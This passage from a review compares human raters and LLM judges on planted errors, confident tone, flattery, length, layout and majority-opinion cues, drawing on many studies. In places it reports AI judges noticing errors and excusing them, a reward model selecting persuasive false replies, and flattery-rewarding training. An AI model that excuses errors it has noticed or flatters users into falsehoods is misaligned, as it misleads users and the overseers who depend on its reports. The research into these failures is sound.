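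Careless workers who guess would also shrink the gaps, but guessing should shrink all of the crowd's gaps in roughly the same proportion, and the gaps in the table shrank unevenly. With expert raters, answers lost about twice as many points for several major errors as for being half as long (270 against 133). With the crowd, they lost about half as many (66 against 121). So the crowd probably gave less weight to facts, and wasn't just noisier than the experts. Wu and Aji conclude that people generally don't check facts thoroughly unless an error is glaring.

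The expert results rest on only 200 comparisons, about three for each of the 66 pairings. The experts' 83% win rate for correct answers over those with major errors therefore comes mostly from how each kind did against the other ten. Each kind of answer took part in at least 28 games, which the researchers defend by citing the US Chess Federation's view that 25 games are enough to assess a player. By a rough calculation, each expert rating still has a standard error of perhaps 50 points. The 270-point gap for major errors is well beyond that, but the 54-point gap for grammar could be due to chance. The experts' true gaps may also be somewhat larger than the table shows, since ratings that all start at 1,000 need more than about 30 games to settle.

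Agreement between the groups was low. Wu and Aji measured it with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The crowd and the experts reached 0.08 with each other. Each human group reached between 0.09 and 0.14 with each model, and GPT-4 and Claude-1 reached 0.51 with each other. The 80% agreement between GPT-4 and people that Zheng and colleagues reported in the same year seems to conflict with these results because it leaves out ties and inconsistent verdicts. With those included, their figure falls to about 60%.

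The two models probably agreed partly because they shared the same strong preferences for length and good grammar.

### Asking about accuracy separately

Wu and Aji suspected that a single overall verdict was part of the problem, because it leaves each rater to decide how much weight to give accuracy. They ran the comparisons again with the crowd, the experts and GPT-4, asking separately which answer was more accurate, which was more helpful and which was better written.

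GPT-4 did much better when asked only about accuracy. It rated short correct answers above long ones with several minor factual errors (1,158 to 993), and correct answers in an intermediate learner's English above fluent ones with several major factual errors (1,018 to 794). In its overall verdicts, it had ranked both pairs the other way round. Some of its preference for fluent English remained, since it still rated the learner's answers 182 points less accurate than the well-written correct ones, although neither set contained a planted factual error.

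The three questions had to go in separate requests. When a single prompt asked for all three verdicts, GPT-4 rated short correct answers as less accurate (1,146) than long answers with one minor error (1,221). With separate requests, it rated the short correct answers as more accurate.

The crowd did not improve with narrower questions. On accuracy alone, it gave short correct answers 963 points and short answers with several major errors 955. A narrower question does little to help raters who don't check the facts. On language alone, the crowd rated correct English only 45 points above the intermediate learner's, compared with 117 for experts and 855 for GPT-4. So people in the first experiment did not tolerate bad grammar simply because they thought it was irrelevant. Many of them may not have noticed or minded it.

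### People and models on the same errors since 2023

Several later experiments have tested people and models on the same errors, though mostly in specialist work where raters look for mistakes instead of choosing the better answer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), people and models reviewed code with a deliberately inserted bug. The people were contractors of the kind who rated answers for ChatGPT's training. The models caught many more bugs, even though the contractors took a median of 50 minutes per task. Some contractors lacked the specialist knowledge the code required.

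Doctors did better against models from the same year. In *MEDEC*, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) used clinical notes, about half of which contained one planted error, such as a wrong diagnosis or drug. Two doctors correctly judged whether a note contained an error 80% and 72% of the time, compared with 70% for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 50% for guessing. The doctors and the model did about equally well at identifying the sentence with the error (66% and 67% for the doctors, 66% for the model). The doctors reviewed only 569 of the 925 notes, so the comparison is not exact.

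Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuards*, later reached 77% on the same benchmark, which is between the two doctors' scores. Their system gives each note to two copies of a model, and a third settles any disagreement. The underlying model, Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro, scored 70% on its own.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer DeepSeek-R1 performed as well as specialists in a test on radiology reports. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, gave 200 reports to eight people and both models. Half of the reports had no errors, and the other half contained a total of 120 errors that radiologists had made at work.

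| Readers | Errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Senior radiologists | 78% | 0% |
| Junior radiologists | 80% | 1% |
| Nonradiologists | 66% | 13% |
| Nonphysicians | 38% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 3% |

Each human row averages only two people. The researchers left out errors that a reader could find only by looking at the scans. They also used DeepSeek-R1 to help find candidate errors for the answer key, which could favor that model, although a senior radiologist made the final decisions. The difference between trained and untrained people is too large for these problems to explain. Both models were more than a year old when the study appeared, so current models may well do better. The two models found 94% and 93% of the 148 errors planted in a separate set of English reports, but no human readers took that test.

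Experts can also miss errors outside their own subject. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate educational videos. One video on cell division placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. All 12 accepted the explanation, though one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The researchers' AI judge flagged the mistake. In a second test, which no model took, the researchers planted 26 errors in the AI judge's scores and showed the scores to the experts. The experts clearly disagreed with the altered scores 44% of the time and with correct scores 10% of the time.

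Crowd workers still look like the weakest group, even on tasks that need no special knowledge. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) asked 124 of them to mark errors in short AI-written hotel advertisements, with the full hotel descriptions alongside. One of the two attention checks was a claim that a Dubai hotel had a view across the Hudson River. Only 24% of the workers passed both checks, despite a bonus for doing so, while two models (Gemma3 and o3-mini) passed.

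Some of the workers who failed may have spotted the Hudson River but marked correct text as well. When in-house experts reviewed 60 of the workers' error marks, they found no real error in 32. GPT-4o also marked far too much, while o3-mini marked very little but was usually right. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), a similar check found only 45.3% of 108 human marks correct, about the same as for the models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a similar result for text classification, a task without planted errors, where crowd workers agreed with other human coders less than language models did.

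### What makes a planted error hard to find

Most recent studies with planted errors test only models, and the detection rates vary too much for one figure to describe "LLM judges" in 2026. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in machine-learning manuscripts, and two older open-weight models caught 12% of them. Instructing the models to cross-check the paper's claims raised this to 22%. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used 357 planted errors and newer models such as GPT-5.5. In astrophysics papers, the strongest single model caught about 62% of the errors, and a specialized reviewing system caught about 71%. Two open-weight models trained for reviewing caught less than 3%. Human reviewers had scored Alharbi's manuscripts, but nobody tested them on the planted errors, so these figures don't show whether people would catch more.

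The type of error matters too. In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) planted 1,024 errors in radiology reports. GPT-4.1 found 66.5% and Llama 3.3 found 54.0%. GPT-4.1 caught 72% to 85% of inappropriate recommendations, depending on the type of scan, but only 34% to 48% of physical impossibilities, such as "metal calcifications" in the brain. The researchers write that trained radiologists would quickly spot these, which is plausible, but they didn't test any radiologists. They also gave the models a plain prompt without examples, whereas Zhou and colleagues refined their prompt over several rounds, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

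Planted errors can be implausible. Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, used GPT-4.1 both to insert errors into reports and to check that the errors were plausible. An expert who read 100 of the altered reports still found six implausible. A model may detect such an error only because the text is odd.

Judges also need to see the evidence. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) started with records of AI agents correctly handling tasks in a simulated hospital system and made 416 altered copies. Each copy had one fault, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped laboratory test. Six open-weight models judged the originals and the copies, and no people took part. Ghafouri measured a cue effect in the sense used here, the share of faulty copies a judge flags minus the share of their originals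 it flags.

When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and could not tell them from the faulty ones. When they also saw the agent's steps and the hospital system's replies, the cue effect rose to 75 points and false alarms fell to 6%. The detection rate alone would not have shown this, because a judge that flags every record also catches every planted error.

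### Noticing an error without marking it down

A judge can also find an error and then ignore it. GPT-4 sometimes did this in 2023, and the newer studies report the same behavior. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from judges that had called a faulty record safe, and nine acknowledged that the agent had reported a value that contradicted the patient's record. In *ProReviewer* (2026), each paper contained one planted error, and an AI reviewer caught 27% of them, more than any other system tested. It had recorded some of the others in its working log but left them out of the review.

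A judge that misses errors needs better evidence or more knowledge, while one that notices errors but excuses them may only need a separate question about accuracy, as GPT-4 did. An overall verdict looks the same in both cases, so researchers should also ask human and model raters to list the errors they found.

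## Confidence, length, flattery and vagueness

A confident tone or a compliment to the user leaves the facts of an answer unchanged, unlike a planted error. Extra length and vague wording are less clear-cut because they can make an answer more or less useful.

### A confident tone hides errors from people

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether people miss more errors in answers that sound confident. They had five language models write product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides. They told the models to give a "cautious, defensive and uncertain" answer, to write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to use simple language, or to use complex language. The baseline had no style instruction. Crowd workers, who never saw the instructions, then marked each answer for factual errors and six other faults.

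A model that tries to sound confident writes a new answer instead of altering the old one, so the new answer may contain more or fewer false claims. The researchers themselves therefore checked a sample of the answers to estimate how many contained factual errors.

| Tone of the answers | With errors, according to crowd workers | With errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
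| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

For every 100 faulty answers the researchers found, the crowd marked about 57 among the cautious answers, 21 in the baseline and 9 among the confident ones. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each tone, so the rise in errors they found from cautious to confident answers could be partly chance. They also knew what the study was about. But real errors are very unlikely to have fallen by two thirds between cautious and confident answers, as the crowd's marks did. Complex language had no such effect. The crowd found errors in 4.4% of complex answers and 5.1% of simple ones, and the researchers also found slightly fewer in the complex answers.

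The crowd workers may have formed an overall impression first and let it guide their marks for individual faults. In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues included answers that belonged to a different question. Crowd workers marked these answers as less factual, even though irrelevance doesn't make an answer less true and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. People also tended to give higher overall ratings to answers that seemed more assertive, with a correlation of 0.68.

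No model judged these answers, so the study can't show whether models share the bias.

### Phrases of certainty and doubt

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) comes closer to a strict altered pair. It introduced EMBER, a set of test answers that differ only in a phrase of certainty or doubt. The researchers took the 20 most common phrases of each kind from earlier research on chatbot answers, such as "I am confident" and "I'm not sure". They used GPT-4o to add these phrases to existing answers, then corrected the 2% to 4% of results that read badly. In the thunder example, the doubtful version might begin "I'm not sure, but the thunder arrives about three seconds later". But "seems unlikely", which makes up nearly 7% of the doubtful phrases, can sound like a denial of the answer that follows.

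The main test has 2,000 answers to factual questions. The judge sees the question, a reference answer and the chatbot's answer, and decides whether the chatbot was right. The researchers count how often a phrase changes the outcome:

verdict switch rate = share of verdicts that change from right to wrong + share that change from wrong to right

The table covers 844 correct answers written by GPT-4.

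| Judge | Accepted without a phrase | Accepted with certainty | Accepted with doubt | Switch rate with doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 47.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 19.8% |

Most of the judges rejected both correct and wrong answers more often when the answers expressed doubt. Larger models were generally less affected, but GPT-4o was a clear exception. It rejected nearly a fifth of the correct answers it had accepted without the expressions of doubt, even though it had the reference answers. Expressions of certainty did not make an answer more likely to be accepted, and sometimes made it slightly less likely.

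The cue effect shows the direction of a bias, but the switch rate also picks up inconsistency, so a high switch rate doesn't always mean that a judge leans one way. In a second test, the judge had to pick the correct answer in each of 823 pairs. When both answers contained a phrase of doubt, Llama 3 8B switched 22.1% of its verdicts, 12.0% from wrong to right and 10.1% from right to wrong, so its accuracy rose by only 1.9 points.

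When only the correct answer in a pair expressed doubt, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 88.3% and Llama 3 8B's from 77.0% to 46.8%, slightly worse than guessing. This bias could reverse a ranking of chatbots. With Llama 3 70B as judge, a stronger GPT model beat a weaker one in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after the researchers added doubt to the stronger model's answers. A developer who trained a model with this judge would teach the model to hide its uncertainty. Warning the judges about expressions of doubt, or having them reason step by step, reduced the bias but did not remove it.

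### The human check, and why it seems to conflict

The EMBER researchers also had nine people judge answers to 100 of the factual questions, with three people for each version. People were right 87.3% of the time when the answer had no added phrase, 87.3% when it expressed certainty and 87.0% when it expressed doubt. The researchers conclude that these phrases do not bias people.

That is probably too strong. If the 300 verdicts on each version are independent, the difference of 0.3 points could be off by about 5 points either way, and with only three people per version the real uncertainty is larger. Overall accuracy also understates any bias, because a rater who becomes harsher on answers that express doubt will reject more correct answers, which lowers accuracy, but also more wrong ones, which raises it. When about 85% of answers are correct, as in EMBER, a 10-point fall in acceptance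 of both correct and wrong answers would lower accuracy by only 7 points.

A fair comparison with people requires the same calculation for the models. Across all 2,000 answers, doubt lowered accuracy by about 26 points for Llama 3 8B, 10 for GPT-4o, 2.5 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1 for Llama 3 70B. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy hardly changed. So Llama 3 8B was clearly more biased than people and GPT-4o very probably was, but the human sample is too small to show whether the other three differed from people.

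Confidence misled people badly in one study and not at all in the other. The most likely reason is that EMBER's raters had a reference answer. If Dana knows that the right figure is three seconds per kilometre, she can reject a confident "thirty seconds" by comparing two numbers. Hosking and colleagues gave their crowd workers no reference answer. The workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but were paid £0.60 for marking a pair of answers. Since the median pay came to more than £13 an hour, a typical pair took less than three minutes, which leaves little time for looking things up. The studies also altered the answers differently, as EMBER added a phrase, while the hidden instructions changed the tone of the whole answer and some of its claims.

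EMBER's second test, which used pairs, had no reference answers and would have been a good check on this explanation. The researchers left people out of it because their results would depend on how much each person knew. But raters who don't know the answer are the most likely to rely on tone. In the evidence so far, people can mostly ignore confidence when they have a reference answer, and some models can't. Neither study compares people and models without a reference answer, which is how most chatbot answers are judged.

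### Five features in one experiment

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested people, reward models and LLM judges on the same altered pairs of answers. They chose five features that chatbots tend to overuse: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For a question about the benefits of exercise, the jargon version contains the phrase "hemodynamic homeostasis", and the flattering version includes the line "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!"

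Such pairs are hard to make because when GPT-4o rewrites an answer to add jargon, it may also tidy the grammar or change the rhythm, and a judge may prefer the new version for those reasons. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each answer twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it. They compared the two rewrites and left out the original. GPT-4o had rewritten both versions, so any general polish should appear in both and cancel out.

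The method can't guarantee that only the feature changes. GPT-4o was instructed to make answers longer without changing anything else, but the longer exercise answer in the paper adds advice to jog or cycle for 30 minutes a day and stilted phrases such as "muscular fortification". The vague and specific versions differ in content by design. They are about the same length, but the vague version touches on many aspects of a topic, while the specific one covers a single aspect in more depth.

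Each feature had 100 pairs. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena users. For flattery, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as one about whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used questions about research on language processing.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For four of the features, the judges were crowd workers from the US and the UK whom the platform had qualified for AI tasks. They could declare a tie and had to explain their choice. The questions about vagueness needed specialist knowledge, so three of the researchers judged those pairs. The four reward models were small and medium-sized open models trained on the same collection of preference data. The three LLM judges were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

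The researchers call the share of pairs in which a rater chooses the altered version its skew:

skew = pairs in which the rater chooses the altered version / all pairs

| Feature | People's skew | Reward models' skew |
|---|---|---|
| List structure | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| Flattery | About 50% | Slightly lower than people's |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Vagueness | Roughly 10–20% | About 61% |

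The human figure for vagueness is an estimate based on the paper's average gap of 20.5 points between people and reward models across the five features. The other human figures are consistent with leaving out pairs that had no clear majority (for example, 33.7% is 30 of 89 pairs). With so few pairs, each human rate could easily be off by 6 to 11 points.

Here raters compare the two versions directly, without a rival answer, so a skew of 50% means that the feature has no overall effect. People and reward models both strongly preferred lists, but people preferred the shorter version and reward models the longer one. People clearly disliked jargon, which made little difference to the reward models. That dislike isn't obviously a bias, because most people who ask a chatbot about exercise don't want to read technical terms like "adipocyte lipolysis".

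These crowd workers preferred shorter answers, whereas Wu and Aji's raters all preferred longer ones. This may be because the extra length in the answers these crowd workers rated was mostly padding, while Wu and Aji's longer answers had room for more information.

The LLM judges differed most clearly from people on flattery. They chose the flattering version in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half. That gap is too large to be chance, even with the small human sample. These people showed no overall preference for flattery, which doesn't fit the usual explanation that models learn the preference from people. The reward models chose the flattering version at close to the human rate. The LLM judges also favored vague answers far more than people did.

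The result for vagueness is weaker than it looks. The three human raters were researchers who knew the study's purpose and understood the subject. Ordinary crowd workers might have found the vague answers impressive too. The vague answer in the paper's main example is also laid out as a series of labeled points, so a judge biased toward lists could choose it for its layout.

### The same rate can hide different choices

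The researchers report a second figure, the miscalibration rate, which compares the choices pair by pair:

miscalibration = pairs in which the model and the human majority choose differently / all pairs

Averaged over the five features, the reward models' miscalibration was 39.4%. This measures how often the models disagreed with human raters, not the size of their bias, and two raters with the same skew can still disagree often. Suppose Dana and a model each choose the flattering version in half of the pairs, independently of each other. Dana alone chooses it in a quarter of the pairs and the model alone in another quarter, so their miscalibration is 50%, though neither favors flattery. It would be zero if they chose the flattering version in the same pairs.

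If people choose the altered version with probability h and a model with probability m, and their choices are unrelated, then:

expected disagreement = h(1 − m) + m(1 − h)

For jargon, with h at 20.9% and m at 47.5%, unrelated choices would produce 49% disagreement. The reward models' actual miscalibration was just over 50%, so people's choices are almost useless for predicting the reward models' choices. For list structure, unrelated choices would produce 19% disagreement, and actual miscalibration was about 13%. It is low mainly because both groups nearly always choose the list.

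For flattery, the reward models disagreed with people on 41% of pairs, even though both had a similar skew. Some of that disagreement comes from inconsistency in the human votes. The researchers measured agreement among the three crowd workers by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Three people tossing coins would average 75% on this measure, and the crowd workers scored 74% on flattery and 72% on length. Ties lower these scores somewhat, but a second panel of crowd workers would probably have disagreed with the first on many pairs, so no model could have matched both.

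Skew is therefore the better measure of whether a model inherits a bias. Miscalibration is more useful to someone who wants a model to reproduce people's individual choices, as long as they also know how often people agree with each other.

### Length and layout in newer judges

Later models don't all favor longer answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models 50 pairs, each containing an answer and a padded version nearly three times as long. The correct verdict was a tie. The table shows how much more often each judge chose the longer answer than the shorter one.

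| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +44 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +24 points |
| GPT-4o | −4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 points |

With 50 pairs, the last two results are hard to distinguish from zero. These two judges can respond to differences in length, because when Soumik cut answers off partway, all five models chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. No people judged the padded pairs. If people dislike padding, as the crowd workers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study did, Llama and the two Gemini models have the opposite bias.

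Soumik did include people in a test of layout. Two people and the five models judged 30 pairs of texts with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the code chatbots use for headings, bold text and lists. The people chose markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the models chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time.

This disagrees with the 89.5% human preference for lists in the earlier experiment. The 57% comes from only 60 verdicts, so the true figure could be near 70%. The earlier crowd workers were also told to pay close attention to formatting, which the model judges' prompt didn't mention. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found in *From Lists to Emojis* that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all strongly favor lists, links, bold text and emojis. People seem to like visible structure, but how much probably depends on the text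 and on what they have been asked to notice.

Another result looks like strong evidence that length affects models' ratings more than people's. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, collected 2,500 answers from 25 models and had people and three LLM judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rate how verbose the answers were. Across the 25 models, the correlation between average rating and words per answer was 0.87 for the LLM judges and 0.44 for people.

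But most of this gap may come from noise in the human ratings. The judges rated every answer, while 151 people rated only 300 of them, or about 12 per model. The reliability of the human averages, which would be 1 if a repeat of the study gave the same ranking of models, was only 0.31. Random error weakens a correlation just as it weakens a cue effect, and a similar correction applies:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √reliability

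For people this gives 0.44 / √0.31, or about 0.79, not far from the judges' figure. The estimate is rough because, with 25 models, the observed human correlation could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.73.

A verbosity rating isn't a preference either, since word count is a sensible basis for judging whether an answer is wordy. Word count becomes a source of bias only when it affects ratings of something else. Contreras also had the judges rate how responsive each answer was, which is much closer to helpfulness, and those ratings had a correlation of at most 0.16 with length.

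Reward models have improved less. In 2026, *One Bias After Another*, by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, tested five high-quality reward models, including the best then available, and found problems with length, flattery and overconfidence despite years of earlier work on these biases.

### Praise and false agreement

"Flattery" can mean complimenting users or telling them they are right when they are wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested something close to the first kind, because they instructed GPT-4o to sound more agreeable without overdoing it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested the second, more dangerous kind in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*.

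They collected 266 misconceptions, such as that sound can travel through a vacuum or that diamonds form from coal. In each case a user states the misconception and asks for a comment. The researchers prepared three kinds of reply:

- a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right"
- a helpful correction, which explains why the user is wrong
- a false reply, which argues convincingly that the user is right

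The false replies came from a model instructed to deceive people. It made 4,096 attempts for each misconception, and the experiment used the one that a reward model scored highest. The test is therefore hard because the rater has to resist an unusually persuasive falsehood, and the politeness of the reply hardly matters.

The model rater was the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. It preferred the false reply to the bare correction 95% of the time, but a preference for length or detail could explain much of this result, since the bare correction is a single short sentence and the false reply is a full paragraph. The helpful correction allows a fairer comparison. The reward model usually preferred it to the false reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the false reply 45% of the time.

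Five crowd workers compared each false reply with the helpful correction. Like the reward model on the same material, they usually chose the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. The researchers had told them not to look anything up, to test how well people can judge answers on subjects they don't know. The workers would presumably have done better with a search engine.

The measure of difficulty does not clearly favor either side. The researchers sorted the misconceptions by the probability Claude 2 gave of their being true, which was very low for most of them. The researchers also warn that a few of the "misconceptions" may be correct.

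A judge that is usually right can still cause harm when a developer uses it to pick the best of many answers. Sharma and colleagues had the reward model choose the best of 4,096 replies from a model instructed to deceive. On the hardest misconceptions, it picked a false reply about 75% of the time. A perfect judge would have picked one about 25% of the time, because in those cases the deceptive model produced no truthful reply.

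More recent evidence suggests that people's preference for agreement is weak on average. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large sets of human choices between chatbot answers. They used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user, from strong challenge to explicit validation. The share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more exceeded the share in which it agreed less by 10.6 percentage points in a set of choices by crowd workers, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a set collected in five countries to study differences in values. In all three sets, the most common result was that both answers agreed with the user equally.

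The researchers also separated cases where the user was right from those where the user was wrong. Much of the preference for agreement occurred where agreeing was appropriate, but when Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the gap in favor of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points. The gap was 3.4 points among the crowd workers and −2.3 in Community Alignment. These are not altered pairs, so the more agreeable answers may also have been better in other ways.

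One possible explanation is that Chatbot Arena voters are judging replies to their own questions. The crowd workers in the experiments on praise and on misconceptions were judging replies to other people, and a compliment is probably easier to resist when it is meant for someone else. OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o, which had rewarded clicks from the flattered users, fits this explanation. If this is right, real users favor flattering answers more often than the human rate of about 50% suggests, and the gap between people and LLM judges is smaller than it seems. Researchers could test this by having people write their own opinions and then choose between a flattering and a plain reply, and having the LLM judges rate the same replies.

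## Expert labels, citations, majority opinion and irrelevant details

A rater may see a note about an answer, such as who wrote it or how many people liked it. A reference works in a similar way, since it points to support from outside the answer. Three cues of this kind are easy to confuse:

| Cue | Example for the thunder answer | How much it should count |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | "A human expert in the field wrote this answer", or a reference to a paper | Something, if the rater can't check the answer |
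| Majority opinion | "85% of people believe that this answer is better" | Something, if those people were in a position to know |
| Distraction | "The author of this answer likes to eat oranges" | Nothing |

*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), a study of biases in LLM judges, lists authority and majority opinion separately, but a single note, such as "Nine experts chose this answer," can contain both.

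### The CoBBLEr experiment

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, tested people and models for bias from majority opinion and distraction. Their benchmark, CoBBLEr, has 50 questions. Half come from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and half are yes-or-no puzzles, such as whether Queen Elizabeth I read Jean-Paul Sartre. Language models wrote the answers. The judge saw two of them, labeled "System Star" and "System Square", and had to say which was more coherent given the question and a reference answer. Sixteen models each judged at least 5,250 pairs.

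The majority cue was one added sentence, "85% of people believe that System Star is better." The distraction was one of four sentences, such as a claim that the system likes to eat apples and oranges or that it can do a 60-second handstand.

For each cue, 75 crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk judged a sample of the pairs. They came from five English-speaking countries, had long records of approved work, passed a practice round and earned $2.50 each. They worked in 25 groups of three, and each group had a single question with 15 different pairs of answers. Every worker saw each pair twice, once with the note about answer A and once with the note about answer B. That makes 750 pairs and 2,250 verdicts for each cue. The researchers counted a pair as biased if the worker followed the note both times:

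bias score = pairs in which the rater follows the note both times / all different pairs

A rater choosing at random would follow the note both times in a quarter of the pairs, so the random baseline is about 0.25. People scored 0.47 on majority opinion and 0.35 on distraction.

### What a score below the baseline means

A judge that reads the answers and ignores the note will pick the same answer both times, so it agrees with the note once, disagrees once, and scores zero. Koo and colleagues expected an unbiased judge to score about 0.25, which is what a judge would score by guessing.

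| Judge | Follows the note both times | Goes against it both times | Bias score | Cue effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the note and is consistent | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 points |
| Tosses a coin | 25% | 25% | 0.25 | 0 points |
| Always follows the note | 100% | 0% | 1 | 100 points |
| Always goes against the note | 0% | 100% | 0 | −100 points |

The cue effect here is the change in how often the judge picks answer A when the note moves from B to A. It equals the second column minus the third. The paper doesn't give the third column's figures.

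GPT-4 scored zero on both cues, which could mean that it ignored the notes or that it rejected every answer they named. In a follow-up test, the researchers changed the note to say that 0% of people preferred the named system, and GPT-4 scored zero again. This makes it unlikely that GPT-4 was opposing the majority, because a judge that did so would have picked the unpopular answer.

Some low scores only show that a model couldn't do the task. The original Llama scored zero on majority opinion, but just 3% of its replies were usable verdicts.

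The human scores also mix bias with guessing. Suppose people followed the majority on a share f of the pairs and guessed on all the others:

0.47 = f + 0.25 × (1 − f)

This gives a cue effect of about 29 points. If people judged the other pairs consistently instead, the effect would be 47 points. For distraction, the same two assumptions give 13 and 35 points. So both notes probably swayed people, but how much depends on how carefully they read.

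### Are models more biased than people?

Koo and colleagues conclude that "most LLMs exhibit cognitive biases to a greater extent than humans". The supporting table compares people with only one model, the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna. Other models in the study behaved very differently.

| Rater | "85% of people" | "0% of people" | Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.47 | Not tested | 0.35 |
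| Vicuna | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Alpaca | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| InstructGPT | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Cohere | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| ChatGPT | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The conclusion mostly holds for majority opinion but not for distraction. On the majority opinion test, twelve models gave usable verdicts at least 80% of the time, and ten of them scored higher than people. Twelve models also met that threshold on the distraction test, but only five scored higher than people. The twelve averaged 0.34, almost exactly the human score, but that average describes them poorly because their scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.82.

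Vicuna is also a bad choice for the comparison. It scored about 0.8 whether the note reported 85% support, no support or a taste for oranges, so it seems to have picked whichever system the note named. Its 0.81 is therefore weak evidence of a bias toward majority opinion. ChatGPT did respond to the majority, because its score fell to zero when the reported support did. It showed more majority bias than the human raters and almost completely ignored the oranges.

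The human scores may be too low, because workers who noticed that a pair of answers had come back, with the 85% now said to prefer the other answer, had good reason to stop believing the notes. The models saw each pair separately, so the repetition could not affect their scores. The people also judged only 375 different pairs, and the paper doesn't give the models' scores on those pairs alone.

None of these models is newer than early 2024, and the best of them were already less affected by both cues than the crowd workers were. The study therefore supports only the conclusion that most models of the time followed a stated majority more than people did, and that distraction affected some models far more than people and others hardly at all.

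### Majorities and newer models

GPT-4 resisted majority opinion, but not all its successors did. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) tested five judges of edited images, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5. A made-up majority opinion raised the scores that all five gave, even on the edits that people had rated highest. Scores rose by 2.65 points for GPT-5.5 and 3.89 for Gemini 3.5, but only 0.74 for Qwen3.5. When the judges compared two edits, their choices also shifted towards the one the made-up majority favored. Judging images differs from judging text, so the result doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 would do worse than GPT-4 on CoBBLEr.

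In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked models the same question many times, with and without a false consensus, and compared the distributions of answers. This comparison can reveal a shift too small to change a model's usual answer. They found that leading models conform.

The human conformity rate in such studies often comes from Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments, in which people compared the lengths of lines and went along with a unanimous wrong group about 32% of the time. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) compares this rate with the behavior of models that read seven identical wrong answers to a multiple-choice question. But Asch's participants sat in a room with the people they would have had to contradict, and they could see the lines for themselves. A model's rate may be higher than 32% simply because its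 question was harder.

### The same words from a scientist or a spiritual leader

Few experiments give people and models the same material with the same authority label. The closest recent one, in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026), reruns an experiment by Hoogeveen and colleagues with six models. The original experiment asked 10,195 people in 24 countries to rate the credibility of impressive-sounding but meaningless statements, each credited to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. For 301 of these people, Guan gave the models the same statements the person had rated, with the same labels. Each model answered once as itself and once in the role of that person, using details such as the person's country and religious attitudes.

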